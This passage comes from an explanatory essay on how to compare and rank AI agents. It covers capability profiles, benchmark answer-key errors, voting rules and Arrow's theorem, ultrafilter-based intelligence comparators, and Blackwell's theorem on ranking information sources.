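Each model ends up with a profile of 18 numbers, and when two models are compared, each often scores higher than the other on some abilities. Larger models tended to know more, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and at understanding other minds. Suppose agent A has an ability of 5 in reasoning and 2 in law, and agent B has 3 and 4. A is the better choice for a task that demands 4 in reasoning and 1 in law, and B is better for a task that demands 2 and 3. For a single task, the demands determine which agent's weakness matters, so nobody has to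 choose weights. Ranking A and B overall would still require someone to decide how many tasks of each kind to include.

The profiles also explain some puzzling results. For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions demanded at most 2 in any of these on the first test, but about 4, and sometimes 5, on the second.

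Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict from the ratings whether it would answer a given question correctly. They report the accuracy of these predictions as an AUROC, which is the probability that the statistical model gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

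| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A model's average score, the usual basis for comparing systems, gives 0.5 here because it assigns every question the same chance of success. For a stronger comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore help most when the tasks are unfamiliar, which is where a forecast is most useful.

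The results are weakest for strong systems. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The scales have no upper limit, but the question set has very few good items at level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues assume when fitting each curve that success has fallen to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight. If a model still answers most level-5 questions correctly, its estimated ability depends partly on this assumption.

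Later collections of questions may not have filled the gap either. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies ability profiles to jobs, using 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. None of the questions reaches level 5 on any scale.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Both approaches take human abilities as a reference point without settling how wide the human range is. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about this publicly in December 2025. LeCun held that general intelligence does not exist. He said that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised, and that they are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through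 the possible moves.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no free lunch theorem implies. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered both the human brain and current AI models approximately general in this sense. He was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

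LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a universal computer, and argue that even if it is, limits on memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They propose replacing artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and could also do tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's measure, although they reject his definition as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

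Much of this dispute is verbal. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn with the resources it has, and these descriptions could both be true. The two sides also have different collections of tasks in mind. People succeeded in creating chess, science and aircraft, so these examples cannot show how much people cannot do. The "tiny fraction" is a fraction of all possible problems, including many that nobody would ever want to solve. If the two sides first agreed on a range of tasks, they could describe human performance on it without using the word "general".

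Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about semantics. They reply that how a field defines its goal affects what researchers build, and that people who believe humans are fully general may aim only to imitate them. This is a good reason to choose the goal carefully, but it does not show that one meaning of "general" is correct. Their definition also contains the word "important", and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

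A factual disagreement remains about whether a broad system must perform worse on each task. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialised system will do better. This follows if learning one task doesn't help with the others. If skills transfer, the same effort can serve many tasks, and a broad system may lose little or even gain. Experiments would have to determine how much skills transfer and how well people or machines learn tasks very different from anything they have encountered before.

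### When the examiner is weaker than the examinee

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, solved 49 when it had web access, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. These results are some evidence that a system can be broad and still reach expert accuracy in narrow specialities, although the test did not include a system built only for physics.

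Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every one of these cases.

Errors in an answer key can distort a comparison as well as lower the scores. Suppose agent A solves all 50 problems on a test and agent B solves only the 40 easier ones, but the key is wrong on six of the ten hard problems. A scores 44 and B scores 40, so A's lead shrinks from ten problems to four. If B gives the same six wrong answers as the key, B scores 46 and ranks above A.

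Examiners and agents can easily share mistakes if they work from the same publications. One TheoPhysEval problem adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes. The answer key was right here, but a specialist reworking an old calculation could make the same mistake. Rechecking the answers that differ from the key would not reveal it, because the agent's answer and the key would agree.

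Some difficulties came from the problems themselves. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they allowed for the alternatives they had seen. The one problem that Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, requires finding an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depends on a somewhat loose reading of the wording. A single mistake can also affect several linked problems. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it, largely because an early sign error carried through a linked set. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

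An examiner's limited expertise can affect the general scales earlier, when someone rates the questions. Zhou and colleagues found that their human raters sometimes disagreed because a question was beyond their expertise. Games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 are less vulnerable to this problem because an examiner can tell whether an agent completed a level without understanding how it did so.

An examiner who could not have solved a problem may still be able to check a solution. The physicists recognised their own errors once a conflicting answer gave them a reason to look. Checking works less well for tasks in which experts judge quality and no calculation can settle disagreements. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents lack physicists' "taste" in research problems and concentrate on details that a human might find uninteresting. They also admit that physicists are far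 from agreeing on which problems are interesting. An agent with better judgement than the examiner could make choices that look just as strange as those of an agent with poor judgement, and the examiner might give both the same low mark.

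## Letting the tasks vote

To average an agent's scores on different tasks, an examiner has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another. Voting avoids this decision. The examiner ranks the agents separately on each task, treats each ranking as a vote, and combines the votes with a voting rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Only the order of the agents in each event matters, so the examiner doesn't have to convert baskets into seconds.

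In the earlier example of two agents and two tasks, halving the marks for the first task gave B the lead. Halving them would not change how the tasks vote, because A still does better on the first task. But A and B win one task each, so the vote is a tie, and an examiner can make B the winner by two votes to one by including the second task twice.

### Cycles among tasks

Under the simplest voting rule, majority, one agent beats another if it does better on more tasks. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this can go wrong with only three voters. Suppose three tasks rank three agents like this:

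| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A does better than B on tasks 1 and 3, B does better than C on tasks 1 and 2, and C does better than A on tasks 2 and 3. Each wins by two tasks to one, so the majority results form a cycle, even though the ranking on each task is consistent.

Such cycles occur in real tests. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results for 23 language models on questions in 57 subjects. They treated each measurement of the same answers, such as accuracy, response time or length, as a vote. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. One cycle is enough for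 a subject to count, and 23 models can form 1,771 trios, so the typical comparison may still be free of cycles.

One way to rule out cycles is to score each agent by its average rank, a method Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781. In the example above, every agent finishes once in each place, so all three tie. But an agent's average rank depends on which other agents are included. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way on high school world history and then added a sixteenth, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth and fell behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

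### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that every voting rule has some defect of this sort. He considered rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a total order, with ties allowed, and proposed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) explains them in general terms, and they carry over to agents as follows.

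| Condition | What it requires when tasks rank agents |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a ranking however the tasks happen to order the agents. |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | An agent that does better than another on every task ranks above it. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two, whatever C does. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no single task whose winner always ranks higher overall. |

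Arrow's theorem states that with three or more agents and a finite number of tasks, no rule that always returns a total order meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets all four but does not always return a total order. Average ranks always give a total order but violate independence. Ranking agents by their chess results alone meets the first three conditions but violates the fourth, non-dictatorship. With only two agents, the theorem does not apply and majority voting works well.

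The proof uses Condorcet's pattern. A group of tasks is decisive if, whenever all of them place one agent above another, the overall ranking does too. All the tasks together are decisive, by unanimity. Suppose we split any decisive group into two parts, where the first part ranks the agents ABC, the second ranks them BCA, and any tasks outside the group rank them CAB. Both parts place B above C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C overall, the overall ranking agrees with the first part against every other task. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, and the overall ranking agrees with the second part against every other task. A further step, using independence and unanimity, shows that a group that can determine the ranking of one pair of agents against every other task is decisive for all pairs. So one of the two parts is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a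 decisive group of one task, which is a dictator.

Gordienko and colleagues respond by giving up unrestricted domain. A rule doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings if the real ones follow a pattern. One such pattern is single-peakedness, which means the models can be put in an order, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measurement ranks models lower the further they are on either side of its top-ranked model. Smaller models might rank higher on speed, and larger ones on accuracy. The middle one of any three models then never comes last among them. In Condorcet's example each agent comes last once, so single-peakedness rules out the cycle, and majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

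Gordienko and colleagues found that the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements they checked. In one set of comparisons, business ethics fitted the pattern but abstract algebra did not. The pattern is therefore not guaranteed, though an examiner can check for it.

### An infinite electorate

Alexander avoids Arrow's result differently, by using infinitely many voters. The proof of Arrow's theorem splits a finite group of tasks until one remains, but splitting an infinite group may never reach a single task. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits Peter Fishburn with showing that infinite societies can meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann described all the rules that do so. Alexander applied their result to the environments in which an agent might act. He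 wanted to avoid a dictator because it would reduce intelligence to performance in one environment, where an agent can match any other by replaying the other's actions.

In his election, each environment votes on whether A is more intelligent than B, B is more intelligent than A, or the two are equal, depending on which of them earns more reward there. An ultrafilter then decides the result. It is a rule that labels every possible set of environments as either a winning bloc or a losing one, subject to four conditions:

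- The empty set loses.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc never makes it lose.
- If two blocs win, the environments that they have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set wins or all the remaining environments together do.

A is more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning bloc, and the two are equally intelligent if the environments where they earn the same reward form one. Alexander proves that A is always either more intelligent than B, less intelligent, or equally intelligent, and never more than one of these.

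Majority voting among three tasks meets every condition except the one about overlaps. Tasks 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do tasks 1 and 3, but these majorities share only task 1, which is not a majority by itself. The overlap condition prevents cycles. If A beats B on every task in one winning bloc and B beats C on every task in another, then A beats C on every task the blocs share. Under the overlap condition, the shared tasks also form a winning bloc, so A beats C overall.

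An ultrafilter can still have a dictator if a single environment wins by itself, and it is called free if none does. Free ultrafilters exist on any infinite list, so Alexander has a comparator that places all possible agents in a total order, respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator. Adding a new agent never changes the order of the existing ones.

### What the comparator leaves out

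Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved, in a precise sense, that nobody can give an explicit example of one. So no one can use the comparator to rank two real agents whose results are mixed. Alexander accepts that the comparator is no use for concrete calculations, and even suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence cannot be defined. Litak, in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, criticises this kind of escape from Arrow's theorem more generally. He argues that economists should not rely on infinite populations when the result depends on an unrestricted axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

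The choice of ultrafilter can also decide which agent ranks higher, as the choice of weights can in other approaches. Suppose A earns more in every even-numbered environment on the list and B earns more in every odd-numbered one. One of these two sets has to be a winning bloc, but the four conditions allow either. An examiner who picks an ultrafilter in which the even numbers win has decided in A's favour. Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a master parameter that contains many arbitrary choices, including how much to discount late rewards and how far to avoid risk. He thinks it better to leave such choices open than to build them into a definition. This is a fair way to treat arbitrary choices in a theory, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement about weights.

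In a free ultrafilter every finite bloc loses, because a finite winning bloc could be split down to a single winning environment, which a free ultrafilter doesn't allow. A could therefore beat B in tests on the first trillion environments on the list and still rank below B. Alexander's objection to Legg and Hutter's measure, apart from its dependence on a reference machine, is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine it almost entirely, although almost all environments are more complex. Under his own comparator, an agent's results in all of those simple environments together don't affect its ranking if each environment appears once on the list, because there are only finitely many of them.

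The comparator also ignores the size of a victory. Beating a rival by 10,000 in some environment helps an agent no more than beating it by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment, so the size of a lead has no fixed meaning. This is a good reason not to compare leads between environments with unrelated units, but it is less convincing when the units are the same, for example when all rewards are in dollars.

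Ignoring size does let Alexander prove an attractive theorem about simple teams of two agents. Such a team looks at the first observation, then acts as one member if it is an even number and as the other if it is odd. Alexander proves that replacing both members with more intelligent agents always makes the team more intelligent. This can fail if intelligence is a weighted average of scores. Suppose environments with an even first observation and those with an odd one count equally. The agent in charge of even environments scores 50 in them and 90 in odd ones, while its rival scores 51 and 10. The agent in charge of odd environments scores 50 in them and 90 in even ones, while its rival also scores 51 and 10. Each agent averages 70 and its rival averages 30.5, but the agents' team scores 50 everywhere and the rivals' team scores 51.

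The same comparator ranks teams strangely against their own members. Suppose A scores 90 in even cases and 10 in odd ones, and B does the reverse. A team that uses A in even cases and B in odd ones scores 90 everywhere, and any average that gives both kinds of case some weight would place it above A and B. But either the even cases or the odd cases form a winning bloc. If the even cases do, the team ties with A, because it earns the same scores as A in those cases. If the odd cases do, it ties with B. Alexander proves that this happens with every team that switches between two agents according to a fixed rule, including teams that wait until the two would act differently before committing to one. Most people would count combining two agents' strengths as a part of intelligence, but the comparator gives no credit for it. Alexander calls his comparators a rather monolithic approximation to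 real intelligence.

He also doubts whether Arrow's theorem strictly applies to environments. The theorem assumes that a voter's choices in one election are independent of its choices in another. An environment's votes are not independent, because if A earns more than B in it and B earns more than C, it has to vote for A over C. Other acceptable ways of combining the votes may therefore exist, although Alexander expects them to be difficult to find.

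### Using more than rankings

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many reasonable ways to weigh these criteria. Okasha treats the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. If Arrow's conditions apply, there is no acceptable rule for combining the criteria, which is a worse situation than Kuhn thought.

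Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that rankings don't record how far apart two candidates are, or how a gap on one criterion compares with a gap on another. The impossibility remains if examiners can compare gaps within each task but may choose each task's unit and zero point separately, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. They also need some way to compare one task with another. Okasha reports that it is enough for each task to have a natural zero and no negative scores, because percentage gains can then be compared between tasks.

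One rule that uses percentages multiplies each agent's scores. In the two-task example, A scored 90 and 40 and B scored 60 on both, so each has a product of 3,600. If the examiner marks the first task out of 50, both products fall to 1,800 and the agents still tie, although the same change reversed the order of their averages. Entering the second task twice puts B ahead, with a product of 216,000 to A's 144,000. The ranking therefore no longer depends on the choice of units, but it still depends on how the tasks are weighted. Okasha reaches a similar conclusion about theories. Once richer information is available, many rules meet Arrow's conditions, and scientists again face Kuhn's problem of choosing among them.

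The necessary information is often missing. In the Atari game *Skiing*, all the agents that Lanctot and colleagues compared scored below −10,000, so a percentage improvement means little. In a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga argues that criteria for choosing theories are rarely comparable enough for Sen's solution to work. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) largely agrees that it rarely works, and says he had claimed only that it works in some cases, such as certain statistical problems.

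Others propose grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* recommends scoring theories with the same set of verdicts on every criterion. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, combines grades by Majority Judgment, a voting method based on each candidate's median grade. An examiner could grade agents this way, but would have to decide what performance in physics deserves the same "good" as a given performance in law. That decision amounts to setting a common unit, so grades make the comparison between tasks easier to express but don't show that it is correct.

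In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) doubts that the theorem threatens science, because some combinations of rankings cannot occur. New data can change which theory fits best, but not which is simplest. In his model with seven theories and two criteria, unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur. Okasha accepts this criticism but replies that Arrow's conditions can also conflict over a much smaller range of combinations. He cites a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one of which always gives the same ranking. If neither criterion allows ties, an acceptable rule exists, but among any three theories, a single criterion determines the order of at least one pair.

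Morreau's objection is weaker for agents. A deterministic agent always earns the same reward in a given deterministic environment, so the rankings of a fixed set of such agents could not have been different. But an examiner has to choose a rule before seeing the results, and will want to use it for agents that do not exist yet. Morreau himself proves a version of the theorem in which the variety comes from comparing different sets of candidates. Rankings of agents also seem to vary widely. When Lanctot and colleagues compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, no two games produced the same ranking, although most of the programs were variants of the same design.

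### Voting rules in practice

Arrow's theorem still allows voting rules that meet most of its conditions, but different rules can choose different winners. In their pentathlon, Lanctot and colleagues suppose that one event ranks the agents ABC, one ACB, two CAB and one BCA. C beats each of the others by three events to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the agent that wins every head-to-head comparison. But if first place earns two points and second place one, A and C tie on six points. They also tie on first places, with two each. No rule that always picks a single definite result can both respect Condorcet winners and guarantee that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins when the sets are combined, so the examiner has to decide which property matters more.

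Real results are sometimes clear enough that the choice of voting rule doesn't matter. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the Atari results, and all nine ranked the program Rainbow first. Only one program, A3C, moved relative to the others, finishing anywhere from second to fifth. They contrast this with Nash averaging, a method from game theory that weights the tasks to make them as hard as possible for the agents. It used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first. When they added a human player and a program that moved at random, it switched to a different set of four games, with only *Breakout* in common.

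Voting rules often need more complete results than examiners have. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can work from partial rankings. It looks for the ranking that disagrees with the votes on as few pairs as possible. For example, suppose two votes are ABC and three are CAB. The ranking CAB disagrees with each ABC vote on two pairs, for a total of four disagreements, while the ranking ABC disagrees with each CAB vote on two pairs, for a total of six. Elo, the chess rating system that turns wins and losses into a number, would place A first here, because A wins seven pairwise comparisons and C wins six.

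They tested the method on 31,049 games of *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game, treating each game as a vote on the players who took part. In predicting the order of finish in games not used in training, it misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players, and a variant misordered 8.05. Elo misordered 8.34, and guessing would average 10.5. The improvement over Elo is small, and each version's figure comes from its best point in training, after which its errors increased. Most of the 52,958 players had met very few of the others, so no ranking could have predicted the games very accurately.

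Fully evaluating one language model on a large benchmark can also cost thousands of dollars. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, therefore compare methods that choose which agents and tasks to test next and update the ranking after each result. On simulated results for eight agents in 57 Atari games, they measured how well each method identified and ordered the top three agents. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, the error (where 0 is perfect) was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, 0.033 for Elo and 0.242 for plain averaging of scores.

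Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers defined the right answer. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so they used the ranking that had the fewest disagreements with the games, which is what Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find. This standard ignores the size of each lead, which averaging takes into account. On artificial data with a known true ranking, averaging did better than Soft Condorcet Optimization, with an error of 0.003 against 0.012 when the tasks mostly agreed. These results support voting when only the order on each task is trustworthy, but discarding the scores can waste useful information. Lanctot and colleagues had already acknowledged this about their voting framework in 2023.

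### Clones

Developers often enter several versions of the same system in a test. Near-copies, or clones, finish next to each other on every task, and under some rules they can change the order of other agents. Suppose a rule adds up each agent's ranks and the lowest total wins. If A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on a third, A's total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's is 5, so A leads. A developer then enters C, which finishes last on the first two tasks and between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 5 and the two tie. If the developer also enters D, a slightly weaker copy of C, A's total rises to 6 and B takes the lead. Neither A nor B has changed, and C and D are worse than B on every task.

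Majority comparisons of A and B are unaffected, since A still beats B on two tasks out of three. Some rules build on majority comparisons to protect fully against clones, even when there are cycles. Ranked pairs, for example, accepts the majority results one by one, starting with the largest margin, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Elo ratings lack this protection. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B among the players, the ratings imply that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many results against B outweigh the few between A and C.

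The method protects against copies of agents but not copies of tasks. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao examined, the two nearly identical tests would still have two votes out of six. Lanctot and colleagues chose to allow this because a method that ignores repeated tasks also prevents the examiner from giving an important task extra votes. An examiner who thinks the two tests measure the same ability has to merge them or reduce their votes, which means choosing weights.

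## Rankings that leave some agents unranked

An examiner who does not want to choose weights can still call one agent superior to another if it does at least as well for every purpose and better for some. This rule establishes that some agents are superior to others, but it cannot rank every pair. In the two-task example, it placed A and B above C but could not rank A and B against each other.

The range of purposes used to compare agents must be limited, because over all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, so no agent would rank above any other. Statisticians and economists have found a limit that works well for comparing sources of information. They fix the question a decision-maker wants to answer and allow any actions and payoffs.

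### Blackwell's theorem

A source of information, such as a medical test or weather forecast, produces reports that depend, perhaps unreliably, on an unknown state of the world. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every decision problem as a user of the other. Nobody could check infinitely many problems one at a time, but Blackwell's theorem gives an equivalent test. The first source is more informative exactly when the second is a garbled copy of it, meaning that someone could produce the second's reports from the first's by adding noise that does not depend on the true state.

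QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* works through a case with two states, which we can call H and L. One source reports H, "unsure" or L, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% when the state is H, and 10%, 30% and 60% when it is L. Tossing a coin to turn each "unsure" into H or L produces a two-report source that is right 75% of the time in either state. This new source is a garbled copy of the original. Nobody can reverse the process, because the two-report source doesn't show which reports came from a coin toss.

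One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the second source is a garbled copy of the first, anyone who has the first can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the second. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves the harder half with an imaginary game. One player chooses a garbling of the first source. The other chooses what to do after each report and what losses will follow, and tries to make the garbled copy do worse than the second source. If the first source is at least as good for every purpose, then for each choice the opponent could make, some garbling does at least as well as the second source. Game theory then guarantees that a single garbling does so against all of those choices. That garbling must reproduce the second source exactly, because if it made some report more likely in some state, the opponent could win by attaching a loss to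 that report in that state alone.

Blackwell's 1951 proof covered only two states. Sherman and Stein extended the result to more states for sources with finitely many possible reports, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

### Two sources with different strengths

Suppose H and L are equally likely. Acting has a payoff of 1 − *c* in state H and −*c* in state L, and not acting has a payoff of 0. Source Q is the two-report source above, which is right 75% of the time in both states. Source P sounds an alarm in half of H cases and never in L cases.

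Q reports H half the time, and three-quarters of those reports are correct, so acting only on them earns 0.375 − 0.5*c* on average. P's alarm sounds a quarter of the time and is always correct, so acting only on the alarm earns an average of 0.25 − 0.25*c*. These are the best policies for the costs below.

| Cost of acting | Average payoff with Q | Average payoff with P | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
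| 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.15 | Q |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.075 | P |

Neither P nor Q is better for every purpose. When acting takes few resources, missing half of the H cases, as P does, is the worse fault, so Q is better. When acting takes many resources, false alarms matter more, so P is better because it has none.

Blackwell gives a simple way to check this for sources with two possible reports and two states. The superior source must move the probability at least as far as the other in both directions. Q's reports move the probability of H to either 75% or 25%. P's alarm raises it to 100%, but P's silence lowers it only to one-third, so neither source is superior. P would be superior to Q if it detected at least two-thirds of the H cases, because its silence would then lower the probability to 25% or less.

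Doctors face the same choice when they decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it. A safe treatment can be worth giving even when the disease is unlikely, but a dangerous operation is worthwhile only when the disease is likely. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which uses Blackwell's comparison to assess what people learn from AI advice, makes this point about medical classification. It concludes that "there is no context-free ranking" when neither set of judgements dominates, and treats this as the correct answer rather than a defect of the method.

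The method does settle some practical questions. Blackwell considers a statistician who knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they occur together as often as chance would predict or at some other known rate. Suppose 10% of people have the first trait and 30% have the second. The statistician can sample from one of four groups: people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait, or people without it. Sampling people with the first trait, the rarer one, is best whatever the statistician plans to do with the answer, and sampling people without it is worst. The other two options are unranked against each other.

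### Ranking more pairs

Dominance becomes much rarer when a question has more than two possible answers. In another of Blackwell's examples, an alarm never sounds in the first of three states, sounds half the time in the second, and always sounds in the third. It is superior to another alarm only if the other's rate in the second state is exactly halfway between its rates in the first and third, even though it looks very informative. For example, it is better for every purpose than an alarm with rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, but if the 50% is changed to 51%, the two alarms are unranked.

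We can rank more pairs by considering fewer purposes. If acting never costs more than 0.5 in the example above, Q is always at least as good as P. Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, keep every purpose but weaken the requirement. They call one source more informative than another if its value is at least some fixed fraction of the other's in every decision problem. A source's value is the amount it adds to what the user could earn without it.

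Suppose a test gives no result half the time and is right 90% of the time otherwise. It is worth more than Q when acting costs 0.8 (0.025 against 0) and less when acting costs 0.5 (0.1 against 0.125), so Blackwell's order does not rank them. By Kim and Obara's method, the test is worth at least 80% as much as Q for any purpose. Q has no such guaranteed minimum relative to the test, because Q is worthless when acting costs 0.8. With two states, their comparison depends only on the most extreme beliefs each source can produce. P and Q remain unranked because each can produce a more extreme belief than the other in one direction.

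Consulting a source repeatedly can also change the comparison. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) compare two sources when a user can take many independent reports from each. They show that with two possible states, special cases aside, one source becomes better for every purpose given enough reports exactly when it has higher Rényi divergences, which measure how much a source's reports differ between the states. The 90% test has higher divergences than Q, so it becomes better for every purpose once the user can repeat each often enough.

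Repeating P and Q makes both more informative but leaves them unranked, because their strengths still differ. Ten L reports from Q make L 59,049 times as likely as H, while ten silences from P make it only 1,024 times as likely. But a single alarm from P proves that the state is H, which no number of reports from Q can do.

### From information to agents

Blackwell's theorem ranks information, so using it to rank agents requires several assumptions. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, point out that the user must know, or be able to estimate, how likely each state is and how reliable the source is. The user must also choose the best action after every report. If two agents meet these conditions, have the same goals and can take the same actions, the one with the more informative source will do at least as well as the other in any decision it makes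 alone.

Real agents often fail these conditions. When acting costs 0.7, someone with the three-report source should act only when it reports H. If they also act when it reports "unsure", they lose 0.005 on average, while someone who uses Q correctly gains 0.025, even though Q provides worse information.

The theorem also doesn't account for differences in reasoning, because it assumes an ideal user who draws every inference immediately. A grandmaster and a beginner looking at the same chess position have the same information in Blackwell's sense. An examiner can include the grandmaster's skill in the comparison by treating each agent's answers as a source of information and asking whose answers an ideal client would prefer. The grandmaster's opinions about who is winning are then a better source than the beginner's if the beginner's are statistically equivalent to a garbled copy of them.

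*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares predictors in this way. It considers perfectly calibrated predictors, for which events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Even among these, Blackwell's order leaves some pairs unranked, and when it ranks a pair, it does not measure how much better one predictor is. An examiner who uses this approach also has to specify which question the predictors are compared on, because a forecaster whose rain forecasts are better for every purpose may know nothing about law.

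### When extra information hurts

An ideal decision-maker acting alone never loses from extra information, because she can ignore it. In a game, extra information can hurt her, because other players may change their behaviour when they know she has it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off by making insurance impossible. For example, homeowners can share the risk of fire only while they don't know whose house will burn.

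In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) describe two rock bands that must each choose one of two days for a concert, knowing that a storm will hit on one of those days. With their figures for ticket sales and costs, a band that knows the forecast always does better on the fine day, so two informed bands both choose it and earn $1 million each. Without the forecast, the bands do best by choosing different days. One then makes $2.6 million and the other loses $100,000, so each can expect $1.25 million, which is $250,000 more than with a reliable public forecast.

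Information can help a player if only she receives it but hurt her if her opponent receives it too. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) discusses a card game in which one player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black and the other then guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither knows the colour, the second player always contradicts the first, and each expects $3. If both know it, both name it and each gets $2. If only the second player knew it, she would name it every time and expect $4.

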